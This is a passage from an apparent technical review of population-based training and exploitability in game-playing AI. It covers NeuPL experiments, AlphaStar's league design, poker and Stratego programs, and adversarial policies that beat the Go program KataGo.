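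Liu and colleagues attribute NeuPL's advantage to shared skills, and they tested this by training new attackers against fixed opponents. The opponents were equilibrium mixtures of the first two, four and seven policies in the NeuPL population after 1,200 epochs. Some attackers started with random weights. Others copied the encoder and memory from an earlier stage of the same NeuPL run but learned their decision layers from scratch. The researchers repeated each experiment five times.

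| Opponent | Attackers with random weights | Attackers with a copied encoder and memory |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium of the first 2 policies | found an effective response, but slowly | found one faster |
| Equilibrium of the first 4 | failed, even after long training | found a way to win |
| Equilibrium of the first 7 | failed, even after long training | found a way to win |

An attacker with random weights has to learn basic skills while a competent opponent keeps beating it. The only reward comes at the end of the match, so it gets little information about what to improve. An attacker with a copied encoder and memory already has much of what it needs. Liu and colleagues conclude that finding new strategies gets easier as the population grows, whereas in PSRO it gets harder.

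This experiment also shows that a failed attack can be misleading. If the researchers had used only attackers that started from random weights, the mixture of four policies would have looked unbeatable, but an attacker with a better starting point found a weakness.

It is less clear how much of the advantage came from general skills. Some attackers copied their encoder and memory from epoch 1,000 of the run that produced their opponents. These parts had probably trained against very similar versions of those opponents, and may have learned to recognise them in particular. Copying these parts from a separate NeuPL run would have shown whether the skills also help against unfamiliar opponents.

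*Fusion-PSRO* (2024), which doesn't use a shared network, provides separate evidence that a good start helps. It starts each new best response from a merger of earlier policies. In its experiments, new policies that started from merged or inherited weights earned more early in training than those that started from any of three kinds of random weights. Policies that started from a merger also reached a higher average reward in nearly half as many games as the others.

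A faster start may not be enough to produce a new strategy, however. In the continued versions of PSRO in running-with-scissors, each new policy inherited everything the previous one had learned, yet NeuPL exploited these versions as easily as the others. Liu and colleagues suggest that these policies never developed skills general enough to support different strategies. In NeuPL, by contrast, the encoder and memory must support all the policies at once.

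### Reading the opponent or playing safe

Using a population also requires a way to choose which policy to play. Liu and colleagues trained a simplex-NeuPL population of eight policies on running-with-scissors. The population contained several cycles, and no policy beat all the others. As in the goofspiel test, they tested the equilibrium mixture, the informed policy and the uninformed policy against random mixtures of these policies. They added the even mixture, which picks a policy at random for each match.

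Both mixtures did much worse than the two policies that adapt during the match. The equilibrium mixture still had a positive average return, because it can't lose to any mixture of the population's own policies and it gains against poorly chosen ones. But it has to commit to one policy before it has seen anything. The uninformed policy can watch what the opponent collects and respond, so its lead over the equilibrium mixture was large here, unlike in goofspiel.

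This result concerns average opponents, whereas an equilibrium mixture is meant to limit losses against the worst one. Random mixtures are not chosen to exploit the player. The deceptive policy shows that an opponent can exploit a player who reacts to evidence, and a new attacker might learn to do this to the uninformed policy. Liu and colleagues did not report testing this, so the uninformed policy's worst-case losses in this game are unknown.

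The researchers tested the population against opponents from a second population, which they trained independently but with the same starting policy. They compared the two using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two policies choose every action with the same probability and grows as their choices differ. In both populations, the first three policies specialised in the three resources and behaved fairly similarly. The later policies were less alike, which the researchers attribute to imperfect best responses.

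The same method found partly different strategies in two runs of the same game. If each run had found every important strategy, the later policies should have been easier to match between runs, so at least one population may be missing some. But some of the differences may not matter for winning, because policies can behave differently and get the same results.

As in goofspiel, a small added network used the uninformed policy's memory to estimate which member of its own population the policy was facing. Against these unfamiliar opponents, the estimates shifted early in the match towards policies that behaved like the opponent. They were less reliable late in the match, when most games had already ended with a tag. Even when the estimate is good, an unfamiliar opponent that behaves like a known one may still need a different response.

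In another experiment, Liu and colleagues varied how often simplex-NeuPL trained on random mixtures, with three runs for each setting. They then played the uninformed policy against an even mixture of eight policies from a held-out population. The policy did poorly when it had never trained on random mixtures and when it had trained only on them. It did better when it had combined random mixtures with the other kind of training, and the population also had higher relative population performance against the same held-out policies.

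This is probably because training on the graph's own rows gives the network strong individual strategies, while training on random mixtures helps it act under uncertainty about its opponent. These outside opponents are a fairer test than members of the network's own population. But they came from the same research group's method, and an even mixture of them is much weaker than an opponent trained specifically to beat the network.

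### Football that looked like self-play

Liu and colleagues also trained NeuPL on two-against-two football in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Each player controls the forces in its own body, so it has to learn to move before it can learn tactics. The fixed first policy applied no force. Policy 2 beat it with quick long-range shots, and policy 3 learned to intercept those shots and score through teamwork. In one match, a player without the ball blocked defenders to make room for its teammate.

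Each policy trained mostly against the one just before it, so training closely resembled self-play. This is expected with a Nash solver when every new policy beats all the earlier ones. PSRO requires deciding when each policy has finished training, which would be especially difficult here because players can keep improving their movement for a very long time.

The football experiment provides little evidence about how well the population covers the game's strategies. Liu and colleagues did not report matches against PSRO, self-play, or outside opponents trying to exploit the population. The lack of cycles in the population doesn't mean that football has none. They point out that teamwork suggests strategic cycles and that ruling them out would require an exhaustive search. If football is shaped like a spinning top, cycles should be rare among unskilled players and more common once players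 can use several tactics.

Other football studies have the same difficulty. *Computing Ex Ante Equilibrium in Heterogeneous Zero-Sum Team Games* (2024) tested H-PSRO, a version of PSRO for teams whose members have different roles, on five-against-five matches in Google Research Football. The paper describes the game as too complex for anyone to calculate or even estimate exploitability, so it compares methods by Elo rating, goal difference against the game's built-in opponents and relative population performance. H-PSRO did better than an earlier team version of PSRO on all three.

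All three measures depend on opponents the researchers already had. A new attacker would have taken a lot of compute to train and might have failed, but if it had won, it would have revealed a weakness that none of these measures can detect.

### Two players in one body

Liu and colleagues tested NeuPL-JPSRO, the version that adds policies in rounds, on a cooperative task. Two players controlled a simulated cheetah, one moving the rear leg and the other the front leg. Both earned the same reward for making it run forward quickly. Each could see the position and speed of every joint, but not the forces its partner was applying.

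Over 16 rounds, the players' average reward rose to about the level of the best methods in which a single program controls the whole body. It was also higher than that of players trained by self-play, and varied less between runs. At first, the front-leg player was unskilled, and its partner's best response was to lift the front leg off the ground so that it did less harm. Later front-leg players learned to help, and the two legs began to work together.

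The researchers also trained a rear-leg policy on random mixtures of partners. When the partner was unknown, the policy tested how the front leg reacted, then either ran the body alone or cooperated, depending on the partner's ability. The approach that helps a player infer a hidden inventory therefore also works for judging a teammate.

This experiment shows that a shared network can hold strategies for quite different situations in a task that requires precise movement. It can't show whether a population resists exploitation, because the players share a reward and have no opponent to exploit. The partners also all came from training, and a partner from outside training with unfamiliar habits might be harder to work with.

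### Six attackers in capture-the-flag

Liu and colleagues' capture-the-flag experiment is the closest thing to an exploitability test in a large game. Two teams of two players each try to carry the other team's flag to their own base, and a capture counts only if their own flag is still there. Each player on the scoring team gains 10 points, and each opponent loses 10. Walls block the players' view, and teammates cannot send messages.

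Players can also paint the floor and tag opponents. They can't move while standing on a tile in the other team's colour, and a player tagged twice in a short time is out of play for a while. NeuPL-JPSRO found a sequence of eight strategies in this game and stored them in one network. The strategies included guarding the home base, waiting near the opponents' base and following a teammate.

After each round of training, the researchers tested whether a player could do better by leaving the population's equilibrium. They replaced one player with a new learner and trained it against the strategies of the other three. Each player earns zero on average at the equilibrium, so a learner that earned more would expose a weakness.

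Some learners started with random weights, while others copied the population's encoder and memory. The researchers trained six of each kind and used the best result, because a single success is enough to show that the population is exploitable. The best learners achieved a positive payoff against the populations from the first five rounds, but not against those from round 6 onwards. The average learner no longer achieved one by round 5. Liu and colleagues conclude that the population was close to an equilibrium, with little room left for improvement.

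The attackers that started from random weights stopped finding weaknesses earlier. According to Liu and colleagues, training every new policy from scratch would have led to the wrong conclusion, after three rounds, that nothing could beat the population. As in running-with-scissors, attackers with better starting weights found weaknesses that others missed, so a still stronger attacker might have found one after round 6.

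Six failures are also weak statistical evidence. If each attempt had a 39% chance of finding a weakness, all six would still fail about 5% of the time:

(1 − 0.39)⁶ ≈ 0.05

If each attempt had a 10% chance of success, all six would fail 53% of the time. This calculation treats the attempts as independent, but all the attackers used similar learning algorithms and could have missed the same strategy for the same reason. The better attackers also copied the population's encoder and memory. If these parts left out a detail of the game that an opponent could use, the attackers might have missed it too.

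The test also covers only one player changing strategy at a time, and a coarse correlated equilibrium guarantees only that no player can gain by doing so. In a team game, the natural next test is to train two attackers together. For example, one could draw the defenders away while the other takes the flag, which might fail if only one of them changed strategy. Liu and colleagues did not report training such pairs.

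In small games, researchers can measure how far a trained attacker falls short of a perfect best response. Wang and colleagues trained one conditional network to respond to many different NeuPL policies in Leduc poker, with each policy's label as an input. It earned an average of 0.26 per game, while perfect best responses would have earned 0.92. Its task was harder than attacking a single opponent, and the separate attackers that Timbers and colleagues trained in the same game came much closer to perfect best responses. Nobody knows how close the capture-the-flag attackers came.

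### Results from other groups

Liu and colleagues, who designed NeuPL, ran all the tests in video games and physical simulations described so far. Other groups have mostly used NeuPL in card and board games. Zhang and colleagues tested it on 13-card goofspiel, where it kept only a modest lead over PSRO with a Nash solver. Wang and colleagues mainly tested it on Kuhn and Leduc poker, and have preliminary results for a version of liar's dice and for phantom tic-tac-toe. No outside group appears to have published a test of NeuPL in a game like football or capture-the-flag.

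Sharma, Trivedi and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Evolutionary Meta-Solver (GEMS)*, proposed another way to store a population, in which one network, the generator, turns a short list of numbers into the weights of a complete policy. The method estimates how policies do against the current mixture by sampling games instead of filling in a payoff table. In tests on Kuhn poker, a game of deceptive messages and simple simulations with several moving agents, it ran up to six times as fast as PSRO, used less memory and earned higher rewards.

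These results support the idea that a population doesn't need a separate network for each policy. However, Sharma and colleagues compare GEMS with NeuPL only on theoretical resource requirements. Their exploitability measure also counts only what the population's own policies could gain, so an outside strategy might still beat a population with a low score.

The most useful outside evidence in a larger game comes from Leenders and colleagues, whose MicroRTS agent uses one network for many strategies and a separate program to choose among them. They compared it with an ordinary agent with the same architecture, training budget and practice opponents, but no strategy commands. On one map, against the two strongest opponents that neither agent had met in training, the agent with commands won 97% and 34% of its games, while the ordinary agent won 55% and 1%. On the same map, the agent with commands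 did significantly better against three of the four strongest opponents overall, with no significant difference against the others.

This agent isn't a NeuPL population, because people chose its commands in advance and no solver decided which opponents each strategy should train against. The test still measures how the agent performs against opponents that its training didn't produce, which is what matters for any population. Choosing a strategy to suit the opponent helped a great deal, but the agent still won only about a third of its games against one of those opponents.

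## Full-scale systems against people and adversaries

People try strategies that no training run has produced, so they make useful outside opponents. Research groups have built systems for full versions of StarCraft II, poker, Stratego and Go and tested them against strong human players. But a program can beat people and still be easy to exploit. In weighted rock-paper-scissors, suppose half of all players choose scissors, 30% choose rock and 20% choose paper. A program that always plays rock averages 0.5 × 2 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.8 points a game against them, while the equilibrium mixture averages 0. However, an opponent who notices that the program always plays rock can win every game by playing paper.

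A rating earned in ordinary matches is therefore weak evidence of how exploitable a system is. Measuring exploitability requires searching for a counter-strategy and playing enough games to find one.

### How AlphaStar's league worked

AlphaStar is the best-known system to train a population on a complete game. In StarCraft II, players gather resources, build bases and armies, and see only the enemy units within sight of their own. AlphaStar had about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes how it learned.

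The researchers first trained a network for each of the game's three races to predict human players' actions, using 971,000 recorded games by people in the top 22%. Each network also received a summary of the player's strategy, which listed the first 20 buildings and units the player made and everything that appeared later in the game. The summary was blank in a tenth of the examples, so the networks also learned to play without one.

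Human data mattered because a learner is unlikely to discover a new strategy in StarCraft by chance. A learner that already fights well with ground units will lose games when it first tries aircraft, so it will stop using them. During reinforcement learning, the researchers therefore gave the main agents strategy summaries from randomly chosen human games and rewarded them for following those strategies. They also penalised every agent when its choices moved away from those of the network trained to imitate people.

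AlphaStar's summaries differ from NeuPL's labels, because they came from people and had no effect on the choice of opponents.

Twelve learners, divided among three roles, trained at the same time. Each regularly added a frozen copy of itself to a shared pool of opponents called the league.

| Role | Learners | Opponents | Return to the human-imitating network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | one per race | the latest main agents (35% of games), all frozen players (50%), and old main agents it can no longer beat or past main exploiters (15%) | never |
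| Main exploiter | one per race | the current main agents, or their earlier versions while it is still losing badly | every time it adds a copy |
| League exploiter | two per race | all frozen players | 25% of the times it adds a copy |

Main exploiters looked for any way to beat the main agents, while league exploiters looked for strategies that no player in the league could beat. Neither had to be a good all-round player. When a main exploiter beat all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or ran out of time, a copy joined the league and the exploiter started again. The main agents then played against that copy and had to learn to beat it.

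The system chose frozen opponents by how hard they were to beat. If x is the learner's chance of beating an opponent, that opponent's weight was:

f(x) = (1 − x)^p

The probability of meeting an opponent was that opponent's weight divided by the total weight, and a higher p concentrated the games on the hardest opponents. Suppose the learner beats three frozen players 100%, 50% and 20% of the time. With p = 2, their weights are 0, 0.25 and 0.64, so the learner never plays the first, plays the second in 28% of these games and plays the third in 72%.

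Fictitious play would give each of the three players a third of the games. In AlphaStar's league, which grew to almost 900 players, a main agent would then play only about one game in 900 against a newly discovered exploit, and could do well on average without learning to counter it. Main exploiters and struggling main agents might otherwise have faced only much stronger opponents, so the system chose their opponents using the weight x(1 − x), which favours close matches and would give the three players 0%, 61% and 39% of the games.

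AlphaStar's 12 learners did not share a network. DeepMind ran 12 separate copies of its training setup, and DeepMind (2019) describes each of the three finished agents as a single neural network. To avoid relearning basic skills, every learner started from a network that had already learned from human players, and exploiters returned to it when they reset. That network was rated above 84% of ranked players.

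This approach needs a large supply of human games, and it needed a lot of hardware. Each of the 12 learners used 32 of Google's TPU chips for 44 days and played 16,000 matches at a time, for a total of 384 chips and 192,000 simultaneous matches.

### AlphaStar against people

In 2019 AlphaStar played anonymously on Battle.net, the official online service for ranked matches, with limits on its view of the map and its rate of actions. It was rated 6,275 with the Protoss race, 6,048 with Terran and 5,835 with Zerg. These ratings put it in Grandmaster, the highest league, and above 99.8% of ranked players with all three races. The final version played 30 games with each race.

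AlphaStar was not clearly better than the best professionals. Dario Wünsch, a professional player who worked with the team, averaged a rating of 6,336 over his 200 most recent matches. Under the rating model the researchers used, the Protoss agent would have had about a 46% chance of beating him. In December 2018, an earlier version won all ten of its games against Wünsch and another professional, Grzegorz Komincz. That version had looser limits and played only one race on one map. A prototype with a more restricted view later lost a game to Komincz.

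Vinyals and colleagues note that the Battle.net test does not directly measure how well AlphaStar would resist exploitation under repeated play. AlphaStar's opponents did not know that they were playing it, and those who met it in only one ranked match had no chance to study it.

### What the exploiters added

The researchers tested the league's design by training smaller versions with parts missing. These runs used one map and one race and were much shorter than the full run. A league of main agents alone produced an agent with an Elo rating of 1,540. Adding main exploiters raised the rating to 1,693, and adding league exploiters as well raised it to 1,824. On the researchers' scale, the 284-point gap between the first and last of these agents means the stronger would win about 76% of their games.

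League composition had an even larger effect on relative population performance, which ranged from 6% to 62% across the three leagues. These scores cannot rule out a counter-strategy that none of the leagues contains.

Four ways of choosing opponents also gave different results:

| Training opponents | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Every past version equally often | 1,143 |
| Past versions, hardest first | 1,273 |
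| Current version only (self-play) | 1,519 |
| Half self-play, half past versions, hardest first | 1,540 |

Self-play alone produced agents nearly as strong as the combination did, but they lost the ability to beat old opponents. Averaged over training, their win rate against their most difficult past version was only 46%, compared with about 70% for the other three methods. A rating based on average results barely showed this weakness.

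Human data affected the rating much more than the exploiters did. An agent trained without it reached 149 points, compared with 1,540 for one that used it in all the ways described above. The gap might have been smaller after a longer run, but AlphaStar is weak evidence that a population can discover a game's strategies by itself, because people supplied many of them.

In the finished league, the researchers counted about 3 million cycles of three players, at least one of them an exploiter, in which each player beat the next at least 70% of the time. These cycles made up about 2.5% of all possible trios. Only about 200 cycles involved main agents alone, and newer main agents consistently beat older ones.

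Two other results suggest that the main agents became harder to exploit. The main exploiters, which were trained only to beat the main agents, did worse over time. The main agents also improved against 17 held-out strategies, such as an early attack with defensive cannons. But each main exploiter had limited training time and started from the same imitation of human play, and the researchers did not train the 17 strategies specifically to beat the finished AlphaStar. An attacker with more training time or a different starting point might have succeeded, as happened in NeuPL's running-with-scissors experiments.

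### Real-time strategy after AlphaStar

Groups with less hardware found AlphaStar's league hard to reproduce. *TStarBot-X* (2020) describes one attempt, in which training exploiters as much as AlphaStar did would have taken more than ten days per round. With less training, the exploiters were too weak to catch up with the main agent, and the gap widened as the main agent improved. Such weak exploiters add players to the league without revealing the main agent's weaknesses. The project therefore added new kinds of exploiter, including one that kept supplying opponents about as strong as the main agent.

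Huang and colleagues (2023), in *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, changed the exploiters in another way. Their program, ROA-Star, gives its exploiters a goal as an extra input, which can steer them towards a particular kind of attack. AlphaStar's exploiters had to find attacks without such directions. A conditional network also takes an extra input, but it stores the whole population in one network, whereas ROA-Star keeps the league. The agents also learned to model the opponent's strategy during a match so they could respond to it.

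The researchers report that the new exploiters found weaknesses more effectively than AlphaStar's and that the main agent was significantly stronger, with orders of magnitude less computation. ROA-Star also won more than half of its games in repeated matches against top human players. Repeated matches are a harder test than a ladder because people can adapt between games, but they are still limited because a professional can play far fewer games than a trained attacker.

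Work on StarCraft since then has produced fewer landmarks. *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (2025) still treats AlphaStar's defeat of professional players as a milestone.

*Pluto*, which appeared in July 2026, plays the older game StarCraft: Brood War. One neural network, trained by self-play, plays all three races and makes every decision in the match, with no scripted play. Before each match, the program picks an opening with a bandit, a rule that tries several options and gradually favours those that win. It keeps separate records for each opponent, so it can switch openings if that opponent keeps beating the same one.

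*Pluto* is therefore not a population in PSRO's sense and is closer in design to the MicroRTS agent. The bandit can only choose from openings that the network already knows, so an opponent who finds a weakness they all share would keep winning. The project's page offers a test version for download but gives no match results, so it is too early to tell how strong the design is.

Self-play without a population produced a top-ranked program for Generals.io, a simpler online strategy game with hidden information. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained one network for seven days on four GPUs, with rewards only for winning and losing. Over two months on the public ladder, it ranked first in all ten weekly standings, and it beat the two strongest human players by 189 games to 67 and by 32 to 18. Straka and Schmid list population-based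 self-play and learning from human games among the techniques they dropped.

One of those players played 256 games against the program, and so had far longer to look for weaknesses than any AlphaStar opponent had on Battle.net. The program still won 74% of the games, which suggests that any weaknesses it has are hard for a person to find.

### Why the best poker programs don't use populations

The strongest poker programs, Libratus and Pluribus, used no neural networks, let alone a population of them. Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm described Libratus in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* (2018) and Pluribus in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (2019). Libratus beat four professionals at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, and Pluribus beat professionals at six-player tables.

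Both began with a form of counterfactual regret minimisation. The program plays against itself and, at each decision, keeps a running total of how much better each alternative would have done. It then chooses the alternatives in proportion to those totals. In the weighted game, suppose the program plays rock and the opponent plays paper. The program loses 1, whereas paper would have scored 0 and scissors 1, so the regret is 1 for paper and 2 for scissors. In the next game it plays paper with probability 1/3 and scissors with probability 2/3. These probabilities keep shifting, but in a two-player zero-sum game their average approaches an equilibrium.

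Regret minimisation suits poker because good play requires randomising in very many situations, such as how often to bluff with each hand, and it adjusts the probabilities in each situation separately. A population instead mixes whole policies. If each policy always makes the same choice in a given situation, getting the right frequencies in N separate situations can take as many as N + 1 policies, so 10,000 bluffing decisions might need 10,001. Policies that themselves randomise can reduce this number, but nothing in the best-response objective favours the right frequencies.

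The programs worked out a rough strategy in advance, then searched during play to solve the part of the game they had reached in greater detail. Such a search has to consider every hand that a player might hold, and Texas hold'em has only 1,326 possible pairs of private cards. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) explain in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* that these methods need more computation as the amount of hidden information grows. They cannot handle Stratego, which has more than 10³³ possible arrangements of pieces.

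A poker program may also perform very differently against people than against an attacker built to exploit it. In *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (2017), Viliam Lisý and Michael Bowling tested several earlier no-limit programs against an attacker that tracked the hands its opponent might hold and chose its bets with a simple look-ahead. The attacker won so much that they judged the programs to be very poor approximations of an equilibrium. The programs had been competitive with one another because none of their usual opponents attacked them this way.

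Population research on poker mainly uses Kuhn and Leduc poker. Results from these games do not carry over to full no-limit hold'em, which has vastly more situations.

### Stratego

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the opponent's flag. A piece's rank stays hidden until it fights. The game combines bluffing with matches that last hundreds of moves. This made it a natural target for methods that don't rely on poker's small number of possible hands and don't need a population.

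DeepMind's DeepNash was the first program to compete with strong human players at Stratego. Perolat, De Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, trained it with R-NaD, a form of regularised self-play. Its single network has four output parts, which predict the result, place the pieces before the game, pick a piece to move and pick its destination. DeepNash reached third place on the online platform Gravon and, according to the self-play survey by Zhang and colleagues, won nearly every match against existing programs.

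Sokota and colleagues argue that the Gravon ranking is weaker evidence of DeepNash's strength than it seems. DeepNash won 42 of the 50 games that counted, but most strong players had left the site by then, and the site's final ranking for the year listed only 25 people. The opponents did not know that they were playing a program, or that it used a fixed strategy whose weaknesses they could exploit repeatedly. Vincent de Boer, a former world champion and co-author of the DeepNash paper, had expected it to do very well at a world championship. When DeepNash played visitors at the 2023 championship, it won 19 games and lost 9, and its losses included games against most of the highest-ranked players it met.

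Sokota and colleagues built Ataraxos, the first program to beat the best human Stratego players by a wide margin. A revised account appeared in *Nature* on 30 September 2026 (Zewe, 2026, *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego*). Ataraxos learned without a population, through regularised self-play, with both sides of every training game using the same current networks, one to arrange the pieces and another to move them.

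A third network learns to guess the opponent's hidden pieces, which allows Ataraxos to search before it moves:

1. Use this network to draw many plausible arrangements of the opponent's pieces.
2. Try each legal move against them, and play on for up to 40 moves with the move network on both sides.
3. Average the predicted results for each move.
4. Shift the move network's probabilities towards the moves that did well, without going too far from its original choice.

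The limit in the last step, a penalty for departing from the network's own policy, was essential. Search with the penalty made the program 123 Elo points stronger than the move network alone, while search without it made the program 362 points weaker. The search assumes that the opponent plays exactly like Ataraxos, so without the penalty it finds moves that exploit quirks in the network's own play and fail against other opponents. Self-play training carries the same risk. During search, the program reduces this risk by changing its policy only a little at each decision.

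The main test was a 20-game series against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion. Ataraxos won 15 games, drew 4 and lost 1. The conditions favoured Niemeijer in that he knew the program would not adapt to him, and he had three weeks to prepare between games and look for weaknesses. He received a fee, plus $100 for each win and $50 for each draw. Ataraxos then won 38 of 40 games against attendees at the 2025 world championship.

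Training Ataraxos cost less than $8,000 at 2025 prices, while Sokota and colleagues estimate that DeepNash cost between $3 million and $4.5 million. Ataraxos needed about 160 million games, compared with 5.5 billion for DeepNash, so faster hardware is only part of the reason it cost less.

In Barrage Stratego, a variant with eight pieces a side, people had more games in which to adapt. The table shows the results of 50-game series against three leading players.

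| Opponent | Version of Ataraxos | Wins | Losses | Draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sébastien Crot | network only | 36 | 12 | 2 |
| Axel Hangg | network only | 29 | 17 | 4 |
| Pim Niemeijer, first series | network only | 26 | 21 | 3 |
| Pim Niemeijer, second series | network with search | 31 | 14 | 5 |

In the second series, Niemeijer already knew how the program tended to arrange its pieces, because both versions used the same setup network, but Ataraxos still did better. After 100 games against nearly the same strategy, Niemeijer had not found a reliable counter to it.

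Ataraxos is superhuman at Stratego, but its exploitability is unknown because Sokota and colleagues report no test against an adversary trained to beat it. They played 22 saved versions of the network against one another, with at least 2,000 games per pair, and later versions generally beat earlier ones. This is good evidence that training did not cycle between strategies, but every version came from the same run and could have had the same weakness. They also found that weakening the regularisation too quickly often made the program easy to exploit, so strong self-play results did not guarantee robustness even within their own experiments.

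### Go programs that lose to a weak player

Researchers have attacked a superhuman program most thoroughly in Go. KataGo, a leading open-source Go program, learned by self-play with search and uses a single network instead of a population. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained adversaries against it in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023). Their best-known adversary won more than 97% of its games when KataGo searched deeply enough to play at a superhuman level.

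The researchers held KataGo fixed and trained a new program to beat it, which makes the adversary an approximate best response. Ordinary Go programs use their own network to predict the opponent's moves during search. The adversary instead used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Training started against older and weaker versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones, so the adversary won often enough to learn. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

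The first adversary exploited the scoring rules. It got KataGo to end the game early in positions that KataGo evaluated as wins but the rules scored as losses. The researchers gave KataGo a defence against this trick and trained a new adversary. This one left a small group of stones for KataGo to surround, so that KataGo's own stones formed a ring, and then surrounded the ring. KataGo rated the ring as safe until it was too late to save it, and the adversary captured a large part of the board.

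The adversary is a poor Go player that human amateurs beat easily, but it beats KataGo, which beats every human player. Amateurs, the adversary and KataGo therefore form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. Under the spinning-top hypothesis, cycles should become rare near the top of the skill range, but this one connects the top to somewhere near the bottom. A rating based on results against people would not reveal this cycle.

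Self-play was unlikely to find the weakness because both players in a training game came from the same network. The network did not recognize that a ring of stones could be in danger, so neither player was likely to try to trap one. People can use the attack once they learn it, as Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, did when he beat a top KataGo program without help from a computer. The attack also worked on other superhuman Go programs that the adversary had never trained against, which suggests that the flaw comes from something these programs have in common.

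Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024):

- **Training on examples of the trap.** KataGo's developers added positions with rings of stones to its self-play games.
- **Repeated rounds of attack and defence.** The researchers trained an adversary against KataGo, trained KataGo against the adversary, and then repeated the process with a new adversary.
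- **A different kind of network.** They trained a new Go program with a vision transformer, which processes the whole board at once, because the convolutional network in KataGo works mainly with small neighbourhoods.

Some of these defences stopped the old attacks, but newly trained adversaries beat all of them, winning more than three quarters of their games in each case. Most of the effective attacks were new forms of the same ring trap, so the programs had learned to avoid particular versions of the trap without learning the general principle.

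The repeated rounds are the closest of the three to population learning, and AlphaStar's main exploiters served much the same purpose. In Go, several rounds did not cover even one family of counters. Testing the defended KataGo only against the adversaries from earlier rounds would have made it look safe.

The KataGo adversaries had millions of moves to learn from, while Niemeijer had 20 games of Stratego and 100 of Barrage, so he might easily have missed a flaw as unusual as the ring trap. DeepMind told Sokota and colleagues that the code for DeepNash no longer works, so nobody can now train an adversary against it. Ataraxos would be much easier to test, because its Stratego code is public and another group could train a copy for less than $8,000. An attack would cost about $1,100 more if it took the same share of the training computation as it did in Go.
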